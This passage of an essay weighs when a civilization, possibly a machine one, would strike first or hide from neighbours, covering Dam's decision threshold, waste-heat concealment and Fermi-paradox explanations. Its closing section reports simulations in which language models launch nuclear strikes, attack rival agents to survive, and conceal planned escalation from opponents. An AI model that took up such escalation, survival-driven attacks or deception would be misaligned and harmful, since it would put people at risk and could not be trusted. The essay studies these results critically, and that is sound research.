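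In Dam's model, a civilization that wants to survive for as long as possible has located a neighbour. It can strike, collaborate or do neither. Time passes in steps, each long enough for a nearby civilization to notice an action and respond. The model covers the present step and *n* later ones, and a choice is better if it gives the civilization a longer expected survival over those steps. In a step when nobody attacks, the civilization survives with probability *a*. Unobserved parties may attack it, attack its neighbour or help it survive, either in response to its choice or regardless of it.

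If there are at least two later steps, the civilization can almost never know for certain which choice is best. Whatever it has seen, an unobserved party could punish one choice and reward another. The only exception is when it has observed that a choice would destroy it, since no other choice could be worse.

The civilization might still have a choice that is better on average. Let *m* be the number of extra steps its favoured choice gives, compared with an alternative, if no unobserved party acts. In the worst case, an unobserved party destroys the civilization after the favoured choice but would have protected it after the alternative. Nobody can respond quickly enough to affect the present step or the next, so the choices can differ only over the remaining *n* − 1 steps. The alternative can gain at most about *a* in each of these steps, or *a*(*n* − 1) in total.

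If *w* is the chance that an unobserved party acts, the favoured choice is safe as long as (1 − *w*)*m* is at least *wa*(*n* − 1). Rearranging gives Dam's threshold:

*w* ≤ *m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

The threshold is the benefit of the favoured choice when nobody interferes, divided by the sum of that benefit and the most that interference could take away. Dam proves that this threshold is below one half for every choice.

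Dam illustrates this with the case that most favours a strike, a neighbour certain to attack in every later step, with a 99 percent chance of success each time. The civilization's own strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, and it has a 90 percent chance of surviving a step when nobody attacks. Over the current step and two later ones, it can expect to exist for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The benefit of striking is 0.722 steps and the most that interference could take away is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

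The next table gives the threshold over longer periods. The middle column applies Dam's formula when help raises the civilization's chance of surviving a step to at most 95 percent, and the last column gives Dam's result when unobserved parties never help.

| Later steps | Help of any strength | Help up to 95% | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.458 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.435 | 0.473 |
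| 200 | 0.039 | 0.299 | 0.474 |

Over the next two hundred steps, even a 4 percent chance that an unobserved party acts is enough to undermine the case for striking a known aggressor. This result depends on very strong help, so it does not rule out first strikes by every civilization with a long time horizon. This civilization has a 10 percent chance of dying in every quiet step, so removing the aggressor gains it only about seven steps, however far ahead it looks. A protector that made it almost immortal could give it nearly two hundred. Without help, the chance needed to undermine the case for striking hardly changes with the time horizon.

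A machine civilization with many backups would also need a protector less. If it had a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a quiet step, with everything else the same, the threshold over two hundred later steps would be about 0.45, even with no limit on how strong the help could be. The very low figure describes a fragile civilization that somebody might rescue.

Reaching the threshold also does not make striking wrong, because the better choice depends on what an unobserved party would do. In one example, such a party has an even chance of acting within two later steps. If it would destroy the civilization for striking but protect it from everything for holding back, striking gives about 2.27 steps on average and doing nothing gives about 2.35. If it would attack whatever the civilization did, with a 50 percent chance of success, striking would still be better. Dam's result applies to arguments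 that assume nothing about unobserved parties, so a civilization with good reasons for its beliefs about them can still reach a decision.

The result does not favour restraint either. For a neighbour that returns cooperation and is otherwise harmless, the threshold for collaborating instead of doing nothing is 0.459 over sixty later steps. An unobserved party might attack civilizations that cooperate, or those that do nothing. Dam writes that the results "recommend no course".

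### How a strike could divert a stronger attacker

Dam constructs a case in which a strike makes the attacker safer from unobserved parties, although one might expect it only to make them more dangerous.

A civilization has located a neighbour that would never attack it. Two hostile parties are also nearby, but it has detected neither. The strong one knows where the civilization is and can attack once, with a 99 percent chance of success if the civilization is still there. The weak one doesn't know where the civilization is, and its attack would have only a 10 percent chance of success.

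If the civilization does nothing, the strong party attacks it, because the strong party values that attack at 0.891 and using its weapon elsewhere at 0.847. If the civilization strikes its harmless neighbour, the strike reveals it to the weak party, which attacks first. The chance that the civilization will already be gone lowers the value of the strong party's attack to 0.803, so the strong party uses its weapon elsewhere. The civilization then faces an attack it will probably survive instead of one that would almost certainly have killed it. It can expect to survive for 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

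The strong party isn't afraid of the civilization, and the neighbour was no threat to anyone. The civilization survives only because a weaker predator got there first.

Nobody could plan such an outcome without knowing about both hostile parties. The outcome also requires the strong party's other target to be worth between 0.803 and 0.891, which is a narrow range. If the target is worth less, the strong party attacks the civilization even if the civilization doesn't strike, and if it is worth more, the strong party never attacks the civilization and striking only attracts the weak one. Still, the example shows that *x*, the expected loss from unobserved parties in the strike comparison, can be negative, so a civilization can't assume that witnesses always count against striking.

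### Which estimates a superintelligence could improve

A superintelligence could probably improve most of the other terms in the comparison. It could increase *s* by designing better weapons and finding more of its neighbour's sites, and it could plan a strike that used fewer resources. It could also estimate *h* better by reading the neighbour's signals more accurately.

An equally intelligent neighbour would make this harder. If a hostile civilization knew that a pattern in its radio traffic gave it away, it could reduce the pattern until it was no more common than among peaceful civilizations. An observer could then learn nothing from the pattern's absence. In Dam's model, even good behaviour cannot prove that a civilization only wants to survive, though it can make some motives more likely than others.

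Forecasting a neighbour's inventions is difficult for a different reason. To know exactly what weapon a neighbour will have in 200 years, a civilization must already be able to work out how that weapon would function. A technologically mature civilization would know every weapon that physics allows, so it would be unsure only about when its neighbour would build them. A civilization that is still making discoveries can't set that limit on what its neighbour might build, however intelligent it is.

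In the earlier example from *MAD with Aliens?*, an attacker that was 95 percent sure of each of its four conditions had an 18.5 percent chance of being punished. Suppose superintelligence raises its confidence to 99.9 percent in the three conditions that concern the target, but can't raise its confidence in the fourth, which is that no other civilization responds. The risk would fall to 5.3 percent, nearly all of it from civilizations the attacker hasn't detected.

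To reduce that remaining risk, a civilization has to search as well as think, and a superintelligence could build enormous telescopes and send probes to nearby systems. Dam calculates how much it would help to know that nobody is close. For the known aggressor over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.525 if no unobserved party can respond before the third later step, and to 0.768 if none can respond before the fifth.

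But conspicuous civilizations are easier to find than hidden ones. Say there is a 30 percent chance that an unobserved party is close enough to see a strike. If a search would detect such a party 90 percent of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If the party is hiding and the search would detect it only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 26 percent. Suppose also that a party that saw the strike would destroy the attacker one time in five. Then *x* is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. With the first section's other values, this difference is enough to change the decision from striking to holding back.

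Past experience can't fully replace a search. Dam shows that a civilization looking back can sometimes establish that it chose well, but it never sees how others would have responded to a different choice. Pooling every civilization's records doesn't solve this, because each record covers only the choices its own civilization made. A superintelligence could still compare many similar cases, as doctors compare treated and untreated patients, but it would have to assume that the unobserved parties in its own case resembled those in the others. It would also need records of civilizations that were destroyed for striking first, which may be hard to find.

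## How well a machine civilization could hide, and at what cost

Several signs can give away a civilization on a planet like Earth. Life alters the planet's atmosphere, radio and laser signals travel past their receivers, large structures block some of the star's light, engines release energy, and everything that uses energy gives off heat. A search can find other civilizations only if they leave some of these signs detectable.

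Machines can do without most of what makes a biological civilization detectable. They don't need air or a living planet, so they could move to an airless moon or build in deep space. They could avoid large structures and send small, slow probes instead of big ships. They could also replace broadcasts with narrow beams. A laser beam that spreads by one arcsecond lights up only about one 700-billionth of the sky, although anyone directly behind the intended receiver could still see it.

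Hiding does not remove signs that have already left. A distant astronomer who could read the home planet's atmosphere a billion years ago already knows it has life. A civilization that broadcasts for a thousand years and then goes quiet leaves a shell of signals a thousand light years thick, which keeps spreading. Concealment therefore works best if a civilization starts early, before it knows whether it has neighbours.

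Heat is much harder to suppress. The energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, and the civilization gets hotter unless it sheds that heat. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures much of a star's light, would give off waste heat whatever its design, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) points out. Its owners could aim the heat away from a known neighbour, but might then aim it at one they hadn't detected. To become fainter in every direction, they would have to use less energy or find somewhere to store the heat.

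### Why cold, slow computers are faint

For a civilization of machines, much of the energy would go into computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The limit exists because erasing a bit destroys the record of whether it was 0 or 1, and this must increase disorder somewhere else, usually by releasing heat.

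A computer can avoid erasing many bits by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running backwards to its starting state. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory, so even an ideal machine gives off some heat.

The table compares computers that erase the same number of bits per second at different temperatures. The surface areas take into account the background radiation that fills space, which is now at about 2.7 K and makes it hard for anything nearly as cold to lose heat.

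| Temperature | Least energy per erased bit | Power needed | Radiating surface needed | Wavelength at which it glows most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1 | 1 | 0.01 mm |
| 30 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²² J | 1/10 | 1,000 | 0.1 mm |
| 3 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 1/100 | about 3 million | 1 mm |

A colder computer uses less energy for the same work, so it gives off less heat. It also emits that heat at wavelengths where cold dust and background radiation already fill the sky. But it needs far more surface area to radiate it. To run ten times colder, a spherical computer the size of Earth's orbit would have to grow to about the size of Neptune's orbit, and messages would take hours to cross it.

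Slowing down has a similar effect without the extra surface. The temperature of a radiator of fixed size is proportional to the fourth root of the power it radiates. If a civilization running at 300 K cuts its power, and so its waste heat, to a ten-thousandth, it cools to 30 K. It thinks a thousand times more slowly, but each joule erases ten times as many bits, so it gets ten times as much thinking out of its fuel.

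### Moving outward

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, propose that advanced civilizations would move to the outer galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their computers. Far from the galaxy's centre, the light an object absorbs is inversely proportional to the square of its distance *R* from the centre, so its temperature is proportional to 1/√*R*. A colder computer can process more bits per joule, so efficiency rises in proportion to √*R* until background radiation prevents further cooling. Supernovae are also rarer in the outer galaxy. The migration would stop where matter becomes too sparse to be useful.

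Such civilizations would be compact, efficient and hard to see, like Ćirković's city-states, and also far from where astronomers usually look. Ćirković and Bradbury's reason is efficiency, not fear of neighbours. They think moving to the galaxy's rim would make more sense than policing the galaxy.

By their own figures, however, most of the gain seems to be available much closer to home. A perfectly black object far from any star would settle at about 3.5 K, given the intensity of starlight they report for the Sun's neighbourhood. Cooling from 300 K near its own star to 3.5 K would reduce a civilization's energy use per bit by almost 99 percent. Leaving the galaxy would lower the temperature to 2.7 K and reduce the remaining energy per bit by about a fifth. A civilization that wanted to be both cold and hidden could stay in the outskirts of its own system, and would avoid a region where hunters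 who had made the same calculation might search first.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest waiting instead of moving. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its final temperature of around 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Converting Earth's mass to energy at that time would power more computation than converting the entire observable universe now. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would spread early to claim matter, then go dormant. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation.

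Sleeping suits machines because they could pause themselves and not experience the wait. The sleepers would be almost invisible, again as a by-product of saving energy. But they would probably leave automated guards to protect their resources from rivals and newcomers. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of guards that enforce a ban on young civilizations launching self-replicating probes on a large scale. Such guards would endanger any civilization that broke a rule without knowing it existed, although enforcing a ban is milder than Liu's advice to destroy every neighbour. The guards can't be preventing all young civilizations from arising, because we exist.

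Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilization can put heat somewhere other than the background radiation. If it owns a hot object and a cold one, heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases bits and puts the resulting disorder into the cold object, until the two reach the same temperature. The total number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects are from equal temperature at the start, whatever the temperature of space, so the civilization gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

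The universe is still full of such differences. Waiting would help only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference within it. Until then, Bennett and colleagues argue, the cooling sky is another reason to take control of matter, even matter that seems useless today. The aestivating civilizations would have no reason to be asleep now, so the proposal would no longer explain their silence.

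The reply also suggests that a civilization could hide its heat for a time by storing it in cold matter instead of radiating it at once. A ball of rock with the mass of the Moon could absorb roughly 10²⁸ joules while warming from 30 K to 300 K. If its surface were well insulated, it could hold the heat from a civilization using 10¹³ watts, about as much power as humanity uses, for some 30 million years, but it could hold the full output of the Sun for less than half a minute.

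### A fast economy and a slow one

By the first section's test, hiding is worthwhile when it prevents an expected loss larger than the output a machine civilization gives up to hide. Whether hiding meets this test depends heavily on how fast the civilization's economy would otherwise grow.

Reiss and Feng (2025) calculate in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that if humanity's power use grows by 1 percent a year, it will match the Sun's output in about 3,000 years. Suppose a machine economy on this path stops at 1 percent of its star's output to stay faint. If what it values grows in proportion to its power, it gives up 99 percent of what its star could have provided. Hiding would then be worthwhile only if the civilization would otherwise almost certainly be found and destroyed. A more easily satisfied civilization might get 99 percent of what it wants from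 the same power, so it should hide if doing so prevents an expected loss greater than the remaining 1 percent.

Suppose an economy has settled at 1 percent of its star's output and runs at 300 K. By cooling to 30 K, it could do the same computing with a tenth of the power. With the numbers in the first section's example, it should cool if it would lose more than a tenth of its future by being found. If the energy saved is worth more than the larger radiators needed, it should cool even if it has no neighbours.

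Thinking more slowly, however, delays the benefits. A civilization with enough fuel for a million years at full speed could use the slowdown described earlier to stretch that fuel over ten billion years and do ten times as much computing. With a discount rate of zero, the slow plan is ten times better. At one in a billion a year, the two plans are about equally good. At one in a million a year, which earlier sections treated as very patient, the slow plan is worth less than 1 percent as much as running at full speed.

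Lasting danger acts like a higher discount rate, so a civilization that expects to be attacked eventually has a reason to use its fuel quickly. It has a reason to use fuel slowly only if being fainter reduces the danger enough. A civilization that feels safe and expects to last for billions of years might therefore be fainter than a frightened one.

### Quiet probes and fast ships

The small, mostly dormant backup probes that Ivliev proposes would let a civilization spread inconspicuously. They would use little of the local material and communicate rarely. Each site could run without orders from home, so it would not need powerful transmitters. The only signs might be a small artefact on a moon or asteroid, odd lights on the night side of a planet, or a short signal that never repeats.

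Such a network would give off very little heat. A billion sites using a megawatt each would together emit 10¹⁵ watts, about one 400-billionth of the Sun's output, spread across the galaxy. The civilization would, however, give up nearly all the starlight and matter its probes could reach. This wouldn't matter if it only wanted backups, but a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would lose almost as much as if it had stayed at home.

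Reiss and Feng consider the opposite extreme, a civilization living aboard ships that travel so close to the speed of light that their clocks run up to 10,000 times slower than clocks outside. Passengers could cross the galaxy in about a century of their own time and rejoin friends on other ships who had aged by the same amount.

At that speed, a 100-kilogram object drifting in space would hit the ship with about 10²³ joules, roughly the energy of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. If its passengers can bear only normal gravity, the ship can move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year of outside time, so it could hardly dodge. New enemies could also appear quickly for those aboard. Humanity took about 10,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes, or about a year aboard the ship. Reiss and Feng conclude that such a civilization would have a strong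 motive to hide, or to destroy possible enemies in advance.

An enemy would have to know the ship's route in advance, because after a year's flight the ship is only about 0.15 seconds behind the light from its launch. An unpredictable course would therefore help, but the launch might be hard to hide. Accelerating a ship with the mass of a kilometre-wide asteroid takes up to 10²² watts, about a billion times humanity's current power use.

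Reiss and Feng assume living passengers and leave machine beings for future work. Machines have less need to take this risk. A machine built to survive a thousand times Earth's gravity could dodge by up to 50 million kilometres in a year, and a machine that can switch itself off has little reason to travel so fast.

### What infrared searches have found

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searched for waste heat around about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven candidates. All were small red stars with extra infrared light, as if structures at about 100 to 275 K were absorbing 7 to 17 percent of their starlight.

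Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found in *Project Hephaistos* that the stars were otherwise ordinary. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but the candidates they examined with a spectrograph showed no convincing signs of youth. In a companion paper, also titled *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at two of the seven candidates. In both cases, the extra infrared came from a distant galaxy that appears about one arcsecond from the star. The original survey had blended the star and galaxy because its resolution was only 6 to 12 arcseconds.

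The others may have the same explanation. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven. Astronomers have since found another small star with a strong infrared excess, and *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) again could not rule out a hidden source behind it.

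Searches for waste heat have not confirmed any civilization, but they would miss one that used as little power as humanity does, less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. One survey relied on wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres, so it could also have missed a cold structure.

If a structure that absorbs a tenth of a star's light can be mistaken for dust or a background galaxy, its owners have some natural cover. A hunter that attacked every suspicious star would waste most of its weapons on false alarms and risk revealing itself each time.

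### Fear, thrift or absence

Liu's argument predicts a quiet sky, but so do other explanations. Kent suggests that intelligent species might stay discreet because they worry that advertising themselves is dangerous. Ćirković and Bradbury expect silence from efficiency, and *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) attributes it to exponential growth being unsustainable. There may also be nobody there. If someone considers fear, efficiency and absence equally likely, and thinks each has a 90% chance of producing a quiet sky, then seeing one leaves the three still equally likely. A quiet sky is evidence only against theories that predict many conspicuous civilizations.

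The silence is also little evidence of whether anyone strikes first. The thousand fast projectiles described in the section on self-copying would carry about as much energy as the Sun emits in a millionth of a second, so nobody on Earth would notice such an attack around a distant star.

To explain the silence, fear must also keep almost every civilization hidden. If a thousand civilizations exist and 99 percent hide, ten are still visible. Hunters could destroy the exceptions, but they can't stop the light that has already left. If a conspicuous civilization appears in the galaxy every 10,000 years and stays visible for 1,000 years before another destroys it, there is about a 10 percent chance of seeing one at any given time. A dark forest could look empty to us only if such civilizations were rare or died quickly. Thrift would have to be just as reliable to explain the silence by itself.

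In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate how many quiet civilizations there could be. They assume that life had to pass several very unlikely steps to reach humanity's level. If so, most advanced life should appear far in the future, and humanity is surprisingly early. To explain this, they suppose that "loud" civilizations expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers from arising there, so any other civilization has to arise before its region is taken. Fitted to the available evidence, their model implies that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

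If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, the number of quiet ones is the number of loud ones divided by the chance that a quiet one becomes loud. Loud civilizations must be far apart, or we would see them, so quiet ones can be common only if that chance is very small. Hanson and colleagues calculate that it must be below about one in 10,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever been active in our galaxy. A galaxy full of hidden civilizations would require almost perfect restraint from all of them for as long as they last.

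Ivliev objects that this assumes expansion is easy to see. If most civilizations expand quietly, we can infer much less from the absence of a visible frontier.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a simpler model that doesn't require expansion to be visible. It extends Hart and Tipler's argument about self-replicating probes to the whole universe. A galaxy becomes "filled" when somebody in it launches a wave of machines that spreads without limit, or when a wave from another galaxy arrives. Filled regions no longer produce observers like us. The filled share of the universe is

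*f* = 1 − *e*⁻ᵏʳ

where *r* is how often such waves start in each galaxy, and *k* depends on their speed and how long they have had to spread. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched a wave. At almost the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Because of the exponential, making the launches ten times more common would raise the filled share from half to 99.9 percent.

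If fear prevents such waves, it must have done so in nearly every one of a million galaxies. But the argument applies only to machines that stop new observers from appearing. Ivliev's probes leave living planets alone, so they could be everywhere without contradicting it.

Observers can arise only where no wave has arrived. Because of this selection effect, finding ourselves in an empty region might tell us little about the rest of the universe. Kipping also considers a rule of reasoning that favours universes with more observers. More frequent waves imply more civilizations but leave less room for new ones, and the balance favours a universe that is about 63 percent full. The limits on how often waves start therefore depend partly on how to reason from our own existence, which is unsettled.

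Absence can explain a silent galaxy with much less coordination than fear or thrift would require, and it is more plausible than large estimates of the number of civilizations suggest. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show why with an invented example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and is practically certain not to be empty. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in that range, several may be very small at once, and about 21 percent of galaxies are empty.

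They then treated the Drake equation the same way. Like De Visscher, they drew its factors at random, but they drew them from published estimates. The average result was 53 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, though the median was only 100 and 30 percent of the results were below one. About 10 percent were so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe. The estimates reflect researchers' opinions, and those researchers may share the same biases. After also accounting for our failure to detect anyone, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that there is a substantial probability that we are alone.

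A civilization that might be alone can still have reason to hide. In the first section's example, giving up 1 percent of output lowered the chance of being found by 10 percentage points. If that figure assumes the galaxy has other civilizations, and there is a 30 percent chance that it has none, hiding lowers the chance by only 7 points. Hiding is then worthwhile if being found would mean losing more than about a seventh of the civilization's future, rather than a tenth. If being found is always fatal, hiding is worthwhile as long as the chance of being alone is below 90 percent.

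## What experiments with AI agents show

Nobody can experiment on a machine civilization, but researchers have let large language models make decisions for simulated civilizations and states. These models are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing. When a model attacks in such a test, the cause may be its instructions, the writing about war that it learned from, its later training in how to behave, or its reasoning about the situation. We would learn much about machines in general only if the cause was its reasoning.

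### Alien civilizations played by language models

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CosmoAgent, a simulation in which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 ran civilizations with names such as Earth, Three Body and Klingons. Each civilization had five resources, including military strength and technology, and a worldview of pacifism, militarism or isolationism. Once it discovered another civilization, it had to choose whether to express friendliness, offer cooperation, refuse cooperation or launch a war of annihilation. A war succeeded if the attacker was at least twice as strong as its victim. The winner took half of the victim's non-military resources, but the war revealed the winner to the whole galaxy.

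Militarist civilizations almost always attacked weaker ones, which Xue and colleagues count as support for Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing our location. But the militarist prompt described a "dark forest universe" and included the line "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated." A second AI agent checked each decision and rejected any that did not fit the civilization's worldview. Xue and colleagues call the aggression hard-coded. The result shows that GPT-4 can play Liu's hunter when told to, but it is little evidence of what a machine would choose without such instructions.

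Isolationist civilizations sometimes made friendly overtures to neighbours that seemed harmless. The rules did not let them stay silent after a discovery, so this result is less informative than it looks.

In some runs, information took several rounds to travel, so each civilization saw its neighbours as they had been earlier. Militarists still attacked less developed neighbours at once, but built up their forces before confronting equal or stronger ones. With GPT-4, the delay changed 62 percent of the militarists' public actions, 49 percent of the isolationists' and 21 percent of the pacifists'. With GPT-3.5, it changed 37, 18 and 9 percent. Xue and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how often decisions differed between identical runs, so some of these changes may be random.

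### Simulated nuclear crises

Later studies used nuclear war scenarios, which also involve weapons that could destroy the victim and doubts about a rival's intentions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put AI models in charge of eight simulated nations, and all five models they tested escalated even when peaceful options were available, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

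Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Every turn, each side declared an intention and chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher, though the higher levels include threats against cities as well as actual strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a rule that simulates accidents turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

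GPT-5.2 was more aggressive and won more often when it faced a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. It won six of the eight games that had a deadline, and typically threatened its opponent with an all-out attack. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the 19th.

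Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that enough pressure can overcome this reluctance. That may be right, but the scenarios with deadlines also had other features that encouraged escalation, and Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate their effects from those of the deadlines. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another gave the entire prize to whichever side held more territory when time ran out. In every scenario, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory. Much of the escalation may therefore have been a sensible response to the rules.

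Models did not reliably keep the peace with copies of themselves either. A game between two copies of Claude ended in a knockout after seven turns. In a different scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never escalated beyond nuclear warnings.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the danger of retaliation. A model advises a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, the state's leaders expect to win, and a launch wins immediately. Every term on the right of the strike comparison would be zero. Touchent tested nine models in three situations and four languages, running each combination 30 times. The table gives some of the launch rates.

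| Model and language | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Already sure to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, English | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, English | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2, English | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The stakes strongly affected Opus's behavior but had no effect on GPT-5.2's. In the last column, where a launch gains nothing, four of the nine models still launched in every English run. They seem to have treated removing an opponent as good in itself, or to have launched because they were instructed to win, whether or not a launch was necessary.

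The effect of language is harder to explain as strategy. When Touchent gave Sonnet an English prompt for the last situation, it launched 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. The rules were identical, so the difference probably comes from what the model had learned about nuclear weapons from texts in each language. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which were not in the prompt. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

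Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got very different results from some of the same models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Their experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios in which a model advises a real nuclear-armed state whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. They wrote another 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, including GPT-5.2, which had launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every condition Touchent tried. The same model evidently behaves very differently when it is promised certain victory in a board game than when it is asked for advice in a realistic crisis.

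Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike added at most 8 percentage points. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Models were drawing on what people have written about these countries, and nobody has written anything comparable about an alien neighbour.

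The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Attacking, waiting and talking

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the first-strike problem to two choices, attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranks attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games of every version.

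| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two agents, exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds, public messages | 43% |

A third agent adds another chance for somebody to attack, but agents were also individually more likely to attack in the three-agent version, where 149 of 240 did so (62 percent), than in the two-agent version, where 79 of 160 did (49 percent).

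Telling the models when the game would end had the largest effect. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, but all its games ended in war when it was told there would be ten rounds. Gemini's private notes contained an explanation. Both sides will attack in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect, so there is nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. This looks like strategic reasoning, although the argument appears in many textbooks that were probably in the models' training data. The result suggests a danger in giving a machine no goals beyond a set date, if its neighbours know the date.

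Allowing messages reduced war, but nearly all of the reduction came before any agent had read one. The basic game had 52 wars, 51 of which began in the first round. The version with messages had 34, and 33 of those began in the first round, although agents could read each other's messages only from the second round onward. Expecting to be able to talk therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the agents said. The effect might be much weaker between stars, where an answer takes decades or centuries.

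Chupilkin's game, like Naudé's games, assumes that destroying a peaceful neighbour is worth something. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) didn't tell their agents what to value, or even to stay alive. They put two agents next to each other with very little energy and no source of more. Each could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had.

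GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have gone from five attacks to one.

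Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from their training data. The attacks also fit instrumental convergence, but that idea doesn't explain why most of the models never attacked, or why the word "game" changed GPT-4o's behavior so much.

None of these later experiments let a model hide from its neighbour. Payne's models could conceal their plans, and Claude did so selectively. Its minor actions matched its declared intentions 84 percent of the time, but its nuclear-level actions usually went further than it had declared. Hiding one's existence is a different decision, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about how a model would make it.

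### Measuring patience and caution

A long time horizon can strengthen or weaken the case for striking, so it would be useful to know how patient AI systems are. *EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and finds the interest rate that best fits the choices. A model that starts to prefer waiting five years when the later sum reaches $128 has a rate of about 5 percent a year. But because the model is choosing for someone else, its choices may only reflect an estimate of what that person could earn by investing the money.

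A civilization that discounts the future at one part in a million per year would wait five years for an extra twentieth of a cent on $100. Tests with ordinary sums and delays can't distinguish that rate from zero.

Many models may have no stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices between sooner and later payments did not fit normal discounting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) suggests that AI systems may need different formulas from the ones economists use for people.

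A model's impatient answers may not express a preference of its own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model wrote that it had no use for money and had based its answer on how people usually choose. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but this one is plausible for a system trained on human writing.

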